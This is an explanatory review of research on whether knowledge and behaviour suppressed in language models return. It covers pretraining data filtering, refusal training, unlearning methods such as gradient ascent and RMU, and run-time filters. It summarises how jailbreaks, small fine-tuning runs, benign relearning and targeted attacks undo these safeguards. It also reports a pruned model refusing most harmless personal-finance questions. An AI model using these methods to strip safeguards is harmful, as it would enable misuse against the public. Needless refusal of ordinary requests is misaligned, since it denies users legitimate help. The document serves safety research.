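# Whether content suppressed or left out of AI systems comes back

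## The claim, and the points at which content can be suppressed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. Some of that text contains material that developers or governments would prefer a chatbot not to pass on, such as laboratory methods for dangerous viruses, ways of breaking into computer networks, abuse, and accounts of a banned protest. Developers have several ways to suppress such content. A common view is that none of them works for long, because the knowledge or attitude emerges anyway. But people often mean quite different things by this, and a finding that supports one version of the claim may have no bearing on another. Telling the versions apart requires some knowledge of how a chatbot is made.

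### How a chatbot is made, and where developers step in

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what follows. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those weights. The developer assembles a corpus of web pages, papers, books and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Even a modest research model needs a lot of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and those models still perform worse than other open models of their size. Nobody picks which facts a model absorbs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data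 filtering*, write that pretraining confers capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training only draws them out in a usable form.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, turns it into a model that answers questions. The developer can then deploy the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send in questions through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model with published weights is usually called an open-weight model.

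Developers can suppress content at four points along this path. The earliest is the corpus, where they can use data filtering to remove documents or single tokens on a topic before pretraining starts. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

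Refusal training, the most familiar method, comes much later. It fine-tunes the finished model to decline certain requests. A prompt that gets the model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak.

Unlearning also works on the finished model but is more ambitious. It aims to stop the model from showing a chosen piece of knowledge, however the user asks. Some methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text, making the correct tokens less likely. Others interfere with the model's internal activity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, disrupt that activity when the model reads hazardous text and keep it close to the original when the text is harmless.

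The last point at which content can be suppressed is during use, when a separate classifier, called a run-time filter, checks incoming questions and outgoing answers. The filter does not change the model's weights, and it protects only a model that stays on the developer's servers, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post that accompanies O'Brien and colleagues' paper, likewise argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible only where every user goes through an interface that the developer monitors.

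Of these four, only data filtering acts before the model has learned the material. Refusal training and unlearning modify weights that already contain it.

### Three claims under one slogan

On one reading of "it comes back anyway," the content never left the model, suppression only hides it, and a little pressure brings it out. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage by Jain and colleagues, who describe the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around unchanged capabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly conjectures that current unlearning methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the model's internal representations.

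If that is right, recovering the content should take little effort and should work with material that does not contain it, such as a reworded question, a jailbreak, or a short round of fine-tuning on something else. The claim fails for a given model if restoring the knowledge takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A single failed jailbreak does not refute the claim, because another prompt may succeed.

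Another claim is that the content is gone but this hardly matters, because the model can work it out or somebody can supply it. These two routes need different tests. If models can work out what is missing, a filtered model should answer questions on the missing topic better than chance without help, and it should catch up with an unfiltered model as both become more capable. If the gap between them stays the same or widens instead, that would count against the claim that models can work it out. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* lists a version of this claim among the objections to its own proposal, namely that a superintelligent AI might infer enough of whatever the filter removed.

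How much can be inferred also depends on the kind of fact. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the founding of the World Health Organization as an example. General knowledge rules out a date a million years ago, but no amount of reasoning can settle whether the year was 1948 or 1949 unless some other text reveals the date. A mechanism or method that follows from known principles is presumably easier to reconstruct than a date, so a result about one kind of content may not apply to the other.

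The supply route predicts, more simply, that the model should do badly when it has only the question and well when the prompt also contains a passage with the answer. A model that cannot use such a passage would refute this prediction.

A model may appear to infer filtered content that it actually learned from traces the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could manage some basic French because the English documents it was trained on contained scattered French phrases. An experimenter who did not know about the phrases might have concluded that the model had worked out French by itself. So before anyone attributes a recovery to inference, they need some assurance that the filter caught nearly everything.

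The boldest claim is that suppression itself produces or strengthens what it was supposed to prevent. If so, a suppressed model will show more of the unwanted content than a twin with the same design and training but no suppression. If the twin shows as much or more, the claim is wrong for that case. Without the twin, finding unwanted behaviour in a suppressed model proves little, because the suppression may have reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that suppression may backfire for propensities, such as a readiness to produce toxic text or go along with harmful requests, but not for precise scientific facts. This would reconcile their results with studies of toxic text that came out differently.

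These claims can all be true of different content or different methods. But a successful jailbreak of a refusal-trained model is no evidence about a model whose training data never included the topic. And if a filtered model gets the answer from a web page, that doesn't show that it learned any of the content despite the filtering.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

How content can come back therefore depends largely on whether the model still has the knowledge it does not show. Hidden knowledge is still stored in the weights. If the knowledge is absent, the model must infer it, receive it in the prompt or learn it anew.

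Deeb and Roger give this distinction an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, and call the answer $Y$. Call the weights after the original training $\theta$, and the weights after unlearning $U(\theta)$. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put less formally: had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. If they would look different, a trace of the answer survives, and someone may find a way to read it.

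Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers run experiments, most commonly relearning. They fine-tune the suppressed model on the target domain, the subject whose knowledge they want gone, and measure how quickly its scores recover. Deeb and Roger object that a recovery time of, say, 500 steps means little without a baseline, because the fine-tuning text may have taught the model the facts afresh. Some safeguards also work by slowing fine-tuning, which lengthens relearning whether or not any knowledge has gone.

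An experimenter can use a control model that never learned the material to check whether fine-tuning restored suppressed content or taught it anew. The experimenter fine-tunes both models on exactly the same data and compares their gains. If both improve equally, the gains came from the data. If the suppressed model improves much more, the extra gain must come from something its weights already held.

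Deeb and Roger tighten this further by choosing independent facts. They divide the questions into five groups of 157, fine-tune the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning one stranger's date of birth doesn't help a model guess another's, so a model that recovers the facts in the fifth group cannot have learned them from the other four.

The researchers tried the procedure on invented people with random birth years, so a model that hadn't been trained on the birthdays could not know them. Such a model reached at most 31.2% on the test group, the best of many attempts, where guessing among four options gives 25%. They also built a model that they knew was hiding the birthdays. They stored the birthdays in the lower half of its layers, with 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning to the upper half alone, which brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays down to 35%. Fine-tuning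 on the other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. Before the fine-tuning, the two models would have been hard to tell apart with an ordinary test.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method has limits. Recovering knowledge shows that it was hidden, but failing to recover it does not prove that it is absent, because a model with every fact hidden in a different place could pass. The method is also hard to extend to skills such as programming, which do not break up into independent facts. Tests on invented facts, such as made-up birthdays, may overstate how well a safeguard works on real knowledge, such as biology. The model has to learn invented facts by fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tried removed such facts much more thoroughly than facts from pretraining.

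For real biology, however, the only way to get a model that was never taught the topic is to pretrain one from scratch on a corpus that leaves it out. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that develops and studies open models, told Fortune that public work of this kind is rare because it takes so much time and money. Where these filtered models exist, they serve as the control for other ways of suppressing content. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned filtered models and a model with a post-training safeguard on unrelated general text, and biological knowledge returned only in the model with the safeguard.

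### How to measure what comes back

Researchers cannot reasonably publish a test on building weapons, so many use a stand-in. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released by Li and colleagues in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000. They targeted knowledge that leads to, closely resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge, and removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The paper reports 4,157 questions, whereas the edition that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668 (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry). Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

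According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, though one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

The multiple-choice format is also a problem, because some questions can be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, without reading the question, scores 46% on the biology questions. This is nearly as good as their unfiltered model, which they stopped training once it reached about 50% on the same test. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions whose answers three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

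Since guessing earns 25%, raw accuracy understates what suppression has done. The chance-corrected score takes the guessing out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the suppressed model} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the unsuppressed model} - \text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means that suppression changed nothing, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report from Anthropic, uses this score for a filter that lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, so the score is about 0.67, and the 2.9-point drop is a one-third reduction in above-chance accuracy.

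Both descriptions are correct, and both are useful to a reader. When the unsuppressed model is barely better than guessing, small errors change the ratio a lot. Chen and colleagues report a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy, and if both figures were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. Ratios that aren't corrected for guessing can also mislead. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides one raw accuracy by another, so a model that has lost the facts and only guesses still appears to have recovered a fair share of them.

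Accuracy measures what a model can do without further training. To measure how hard it is to get the content back, researchers count the fine-tuning tokens a suppressed model needs to match an unsuppressed one. The more tokens it needs, the greater its tamper resistance. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, fine-tuned each of their models on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They chose the learning rate that got each model there in the fewest steps, because inefficient fine-tuning would make any safeguard look strong. EleutherAI speaks of resistance because it does not expect a filtered model to hold out against unlimited good data. Whether the number of tokens required deters anyone depends on how hard the right text is to obtain.

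The remaining measure, compute slowdown, applies to pretraining. It is based on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given kind of text. Rathi and Radford take a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. If the unfiltered model would have needed a hundredth of the filtered model's computation, the slowdown is a hundredfold. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, and their strictest filter, they report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold.

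The factor of 7,000 calls for some caution because it seems to rest on extending the unfiltered trend well below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. Their models span about two orders of magnitude in computation, and 7,000 is nearly four. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability. One of their filters switches off learning on medical tokens, which directly affects what the loss measures, so they also tested their largest models on medical exam questions and free-form answers.

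## Refusal training and the return of refused behaviour

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often add preference training, which rewards the answers that people or another model judge to be better. Both steps make the model more likely to refuse, without targeting the knowledge behind a forbidden answer. They might still damage that knowledge as a side effect, so researchers have looked inside fine-tuned models and tried to undo the training.

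### A wrapper around abilities that survive

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, give the best-known account of what fine-tuning does. Suppose pretraining has taught a model to compute some function $f$ of its input $x$. They found that fine-tuning usually kept $f$ and added a small extra step $g$, so the model now produced $g(f(x))$. They call $g$ a wrapper, and $f$ remains if someone removes it.

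In one experiment, for example, they trained a small model to count letters in strings, almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one, which it did. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons brought back the old behaviour. Retraining on the original task also restored it, in about 3,000 steps. This was moderately faster than for a control model that had previously learned to count only b, which needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

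A second experiment comes closer to refusal. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of these models then wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control whose pretraining data had contained none. When the researchers trained both to write twists, the first model reached 56% after 30 steps and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up (81% against 75%), so the surviving ability showed up as a head start. These percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth and each may rest on as few as 16 stories. The models' loss gives firmer evidence, since the fine-tuned models took only 30 to 300 steps to reach a level that the control never reached.

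All of this comes from small models and artificial tasks, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes did alter the underlying computation. But researchers have found something similar in real chatbots. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and in two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Disabling those weights in five to seven consecutive layers made the models about as compliant as disabling them throughout the network, which has 32 to 64 layers depending on the model. They compare refusal to a gate, and the abilities behind it are spread much more widely through the network.

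### Why jailbreaks are possible

A jailbreak gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, without changing any of its weights. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attribute the success of jailbreaks to two features of how developers train chatbots.

One explanation is that the training objectives conflict. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but someone can word a harmful request so that refusing it would break an otherwise innocent instruction or be an implausible continuation. The model may then comply because the other two objectives outweigh refusal. When Wei and colleagues altered these requests, known as jailbreaks, to remove the conflict, they stopped working, which is decent evidence that the conflict was responsible.

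The second explanation is that the examples of refusal in safety training come from a much narrower range of languages, formats and styles than pretraining data. A model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. This implies that a disguise should fail if the model cannot decode it. Orgad and colleagues encountered such a case and had to drop one type of disguised request from their tests of Llama 3.1 8B.

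In 2023, Wei and colleagues used jailbreaks built on these two causes to get on-topic answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. They doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because a larger model's objectives can still conflict and a more capable model can process more kinds of input that its safety training may not have covered. Developers have since added run-time filters to catch jailbreaks.

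*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers still do not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

If refusal training changes a model only superficially and leaves its abilities intact, a little fine-tuning should undo it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* on two chatbots, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model on a small set of examples and then gave it 330 new harmful instructions from 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

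| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them toxic | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a general instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The smallest of these attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the smallest on Llama-2 took five weight updates. Ten examples can hardly teach a model how to answer requests in 11 categories, so the answers must have drawn on knowledge the model already had. The examples that contained nothing toxic are even clearer evidence of this. Knowledge that a model refuses to share is therefore hidden, in the sense set out earlier.

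The last two rows matter because people fine-tune chatbots on datasets like Alpaca and Dolly to make them more useful, with no intention of removing safeguards. The damage was smaller than with harmful examples but far from negligible. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data partly restored the model's refusal behaviour. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Only a company that controls the fine-tuning can require this mixture, so it does not protect open-weight models.

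Those models are now old, and researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives 0 to a refusal and 1 to a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer.

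Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. This score is an average grade, not the share of attacks that succeeded, so it cannot be compared with the percentages from 2023. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of tamper resistance by Casper and colleagues. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

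The main comparison only covers models with up to 8 billion weights, whereas the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, so the result may not hold for the largest open-weight models. Still, it makes it hard to argue that refusal training was fragile only in its early days.

### Removing the means of answering

Orgad and colleagues went a step further than studying the gate and tried to disable what lies behind it. They did this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. To find the right weights, they first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. They then scored every weight $W$ by

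$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answer. From the weights with the most negative scores they took out any that also mattered for ordinary, harmless instructions, and pruned the rest. This came to between five and ten weights in every million.

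This small amount of pruning had a large effect. Under one jailbreak, Llama's StrongREJECT score dropped from 0.55 to 0.04. A model that could no longer refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Pruning was less effective against two jailbreaks combined. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. General abilities held up fairly well, with the largest loss in following instructions.

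Pruning weights chosen from one category of harm, such as malware, also reduced answers to harmful requests in others, such as hate speech. This suggests that the model relies on some of the same weights to comply with very different harmful requests. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had no comparable effect. When Orgad and colleagues used the method to remove factual knowledge, the model's other abilities declined too.

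With refusal bypassed, the pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful. A judge model rated Llama's explanations at 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6, and the smaller Qwen model's at 3.9, down from 5.0. Pruning impaired the detection of harmful requests more than the main finding suggests. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it also flagged 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%. In conversation, it refused 70% of innocent questions about personal finance, up from about 2%.

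Orgad and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning would bring the harmful answers back. Thirty harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to produce them, as measured by StrongREJECT. But when the researchers read the answers, many had the structure and vocabulary of a harmful response but little usable content. Asked for a tool to generate fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. These answers scored 0.95 and 0.81 on StrongREJECT. In another case, the pruned model answered a request for a poem praising the Holocaust with a poem condemning it, and got a higher harmfulness score than the unpruned model, which had complied.

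They therefore asked a judge model to rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models without pruning had a median rating of 9. Pruning lowered the ratings and produced more answers rated between 1 and 4, although some recovered answers remained useful. Pruning also reduced how much refused behaviour returned after harmless fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the pruned Llama scored 0.04 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.30 for the unpruned one. The gap was much smaller in the largest model, where the scores were 0.15 and 0.22.

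Pruning removed part of the machinery that turns knowledge into a harmful answer. Most of the knowledge itself seems to have stayed, since the models could still explain the harm and 30 examples were too few to teach them the subject matter again. The missing substance is harder to interpret, because pruning may have destroyed some knowledge, or 30 examples may have been too few to repair the machinery fully. A longer run of fine-tuning, with a control that never had the knowledge, would help to separate these explanations.

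The study also complicates the wrapper account. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from general ability much more easily in models that had gone through refusal and preference training than in models that had only been pretrained. In checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo 3's training, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only once preference training began. If they are right that this training caused the change, then besides teaching models to refuse, it concentrates the means of producing harmful answers in fewer weights, without disabling them. They say they cannot fully separate the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

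### The quality of recovered answers

Like the pruned models, a jailbroken model may give hollow answers rather than the ones it would have given without refusal training. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success and did not grade its accuracy, though they remark that the answers often seemed informative.

Grading is difficult because judging instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and no model without safeguards may be available for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to decline questions on school mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. They also reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it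 refuse. The loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}$$

where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model did not refuse. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak recovered everything, and a tax of 1 that no answer was right.

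The loss of accuracy varied widely across eight jailbreaks. Some methods that rewrite the request were good at getting the model to answer but reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while other methods barely reduced it. This variation may explain why earlier studies disagreed. StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, found little loss but tried only one jailbreak.

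On the biology questions, which come from WMDP, the tax probably understates the damage because it ignores guessing, as Deeb and Roger's recovery rate does. If a model answered 75% correctly before refusal training and only guessed among four options after the jailbreak, its tax would be about 67%, even though it had lost all its useful knowledge.

The objection is sound for many individual jailbreaks, and counting non-refusals will exaggerate what they recover. But it does little to show that refusal training removes knowledge. The best jailbreaks restored nearly all of the same models' original accuracy, so the losses under the others came from the jailbreaks themselves. Tampering with weights also damages a model's abilities when attackers push it too far. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models complied readily but may have become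 too impaired to give practical help. With the limit in place, each of the 21 models still had at least one attack that made it compliant and left it largely capable.

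## Unlearning, and how much erased knowledge comes back

A model trained to refuse a question mostly keeps the knowledge needed to answer it. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge without the expense of pretraining a new model. The developer assembles a forget set of text or questions from the target domain, and usually a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well. Most methods then fine-tune the model on both sets and differ mainly in how they use the forget set.

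### How gradient ascent and RMU work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, moving every weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, write its objective as

$$L_{GA}(w) = -\frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{x \in D_u} \ell(x, w)$$

where $D_u$ is the forget set and $\ell(x, w)$ is the loss on text $x$ of a model with weights $w$. Because of the minus sign, minimising this quantity makes the model steadily worse at predicting the forget set.

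Gradient ascent has no built-in limit and doesn't protect the model's other abilities, so too much of it leaves a model that produces gibberish. Developers therefore often add the ordinary loss on the retain set, a variant called gradient difference. Another variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a copy of the original and makes smaller updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

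Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP test, acts inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and passes it on to the next layer. The developer picks one layer, draws a random vector $u$ and multiplies it by a constant $c$. Fine-tuning then minimises

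$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert M_w(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert M_w(x) - M_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $M_w(x)$ is the representation at that layer in the model under training and $M_0(x)$ is the representation in the original model. The first term pushes everything from the target domain toward the same meaningless point, so later layers have little to work with. The second holds other text where it was, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly.

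Both methods look successful on an ordinary test. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 51.8% to 30.9% on WMDP questions. A model trained with gradient ascent scored 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

### Fine-tuning on other facts

Deeb and Roger used their test for hidden knowledge on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning the model on some of the erased facts and testing it on others. To erase the facts, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training the model on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate subjects, and 785 WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. They mainly considered unlearning runs that reduced the model's accuracy on the material to be kept by no more than 5%.

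After fine-tuning, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Knowing when Juan Carlos became King of Spain doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released, so the fine-tuning must have restored access to dates that were still stored in the model.

The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 75% on four-option questions after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 66%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 50 points for the original and 41 for the unlearned model, a ratio of 82%. If the original scored 50%, the corrected ratio would be 76%. Most of the knowledge still came back, but less than the 88% suggests.

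Correcting for guessing matters more for the invented birthdays, where two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate of at least 25%, so little or none of the erased knowledge had returned in those two cases.

The fine-tuning might also have taught the model something about the test, such as to pick the longest answer on the WMDP biology questions. Picking the longest answer can't explain the results on historical dates, where all four options are years, so those results are better evidence that unlearning had hidden the facts.

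Stronger unlearning did not prevent fine-tuning from recovering the erased knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, yet accuracy on the erased dates was still high after fine-tuning. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. With a more thorough search for training settings, the RepNoise model matched the original model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

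### Relearning from harmless text

Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary public text can restore hazardous knowledge, since an attacker may not have a list of the erased facts to train on. They call this benign relearning. For WMDP, they chose 15 questions, had GPT-4 write general background on their subjects, and checked the text to remove any passage that gave away an answer. They fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 questions without answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. For models unlearned with gradient ascent, the average grade rose from 1.27 before relearning to 6.2 after it, close to the quality of the original model's answers.

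How much accuracy recovered depended on the text used for fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice version, where the model had dropped to 24.7%, fine-tuning on gibberish raised accuracy only to 25.1%, so fine-tuning alone did not restore the knowledge. The background text raised it to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%.

That comparison leaves open whether the background text taught the model some biology. Hu and colleagues ran a stronger control in a different experiment, using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a small model on the whole set, erased ten of the authors with gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on questions that mentioned only one book by each. After 30 steps, the model named other books by the same authors in 40% of cases. A copy of the base model trained only on those questions never named one. Similar controls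 showed no gain for passages from a Harry Potter novel or for a set of artificial name lists, but they report no such control for WMDP. The evidence that harmless text revives hidden knowledge is therefore stronger for invented books than for biology.

In the name-list experiment, relearning also depended on how often the erased names had appeared together. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists containing "Anthony Mark", erased the pair, and fine-tuned the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, "Mark" came back in all 100 tests after 17 steps. With three appearances it came back in 23, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made the model less likely to produce either name but left the link between them, so restoring one could restore the other if the link was strong.

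After RMU was applied to Zephyr, relearning raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, nearly the original level, but raised the grade for its written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24. Many of those answers were just one token repeated. An attack that used knowledge of which layer RMU had altered raised the grade to 4.84, compared with 5.92 for the original model, but lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 40.3%. A model can therefore score high on multiple-choice questions and still be of almost no practical use to an attacker, at least until the attacker knows more about the safeguard.

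### Why the knowledge returns

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that benign relearning depends more on the form of the sentences in the fine-tuning text than on how closely the text relates to the erased topic. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark that had concluded that text closer to the topic restores more. BLUR's sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so the models received different amounts of fine-tuning. When the researchers equalized the number of steps and scored each model at its best step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about the characters did.

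This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' gibberish result, but the two groups measured recovery differently. Yoon and colleagues scored how much the wording of an answer overlapped with that of the original model's answer. A model can improve on that score by regaining its usual phrasing without regaining the fact.

Their main experiment avoids this weakness because it counts only exact names. They erased ten TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model and tested whether it could give each author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors. The second set asked for full names in the same wording, but of different authors. They measured similarity of form by

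$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. By this measure the name questions were much closer to the test (0.45) than the questions about the right authors (0.23). They also restored more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the right authors restored nothing, even though many of them contained the very names the test asked for. The name questions about strangers brought names back within a few steps.

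To explain this, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name itself, and compared the loss on the two parts. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the template than on the name. Fine-tuning on sentences with the same template then restored the template, and the name came back with it.

If so, varying the wording should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, and after 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, no names returned. Unlearning also did less damage because the model needed fewer steps. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

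The explanation fits TOFU well because its questions are so uniform. But the successful fine-tuning set resembled the test in both its wording and the kind of fact it asked for, and the experiment does not fully separate the two. A suppressed template also can't account for everything Deeb and Roger found, since they erased facts written as prose and recovered them with multiple-choice questions. Still, if wording matters even in part, companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a problem, because they can reject training data on a forbidden subject but can't reject everything phrased like it.

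Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined the weights to find out why erased knowledge comes back. Nobody can read individual facts off the weights of a large language model, so they used two-layer networks that learn to recognise logical formulas. Each formula consists of several clauses, each a set of variables that must all be true. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the weights, and the researchers treated each clause as one piece of knowledge.

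In one experiment, a clause was erased from a network by gradient ascent, and the network was then fine-tuned on only the other clauses. In 46% of runs, it recognised the erased clause again at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data. The same happened in 83% of runs with a second method, which subtracts the weight change that learning the clause would produce. Neither method had changed the clause's pattern much. The cosine distance between the patterns before and after erasure was at most 0.017, on a scale where 0 means an identical direction and 1 an unrelated one.

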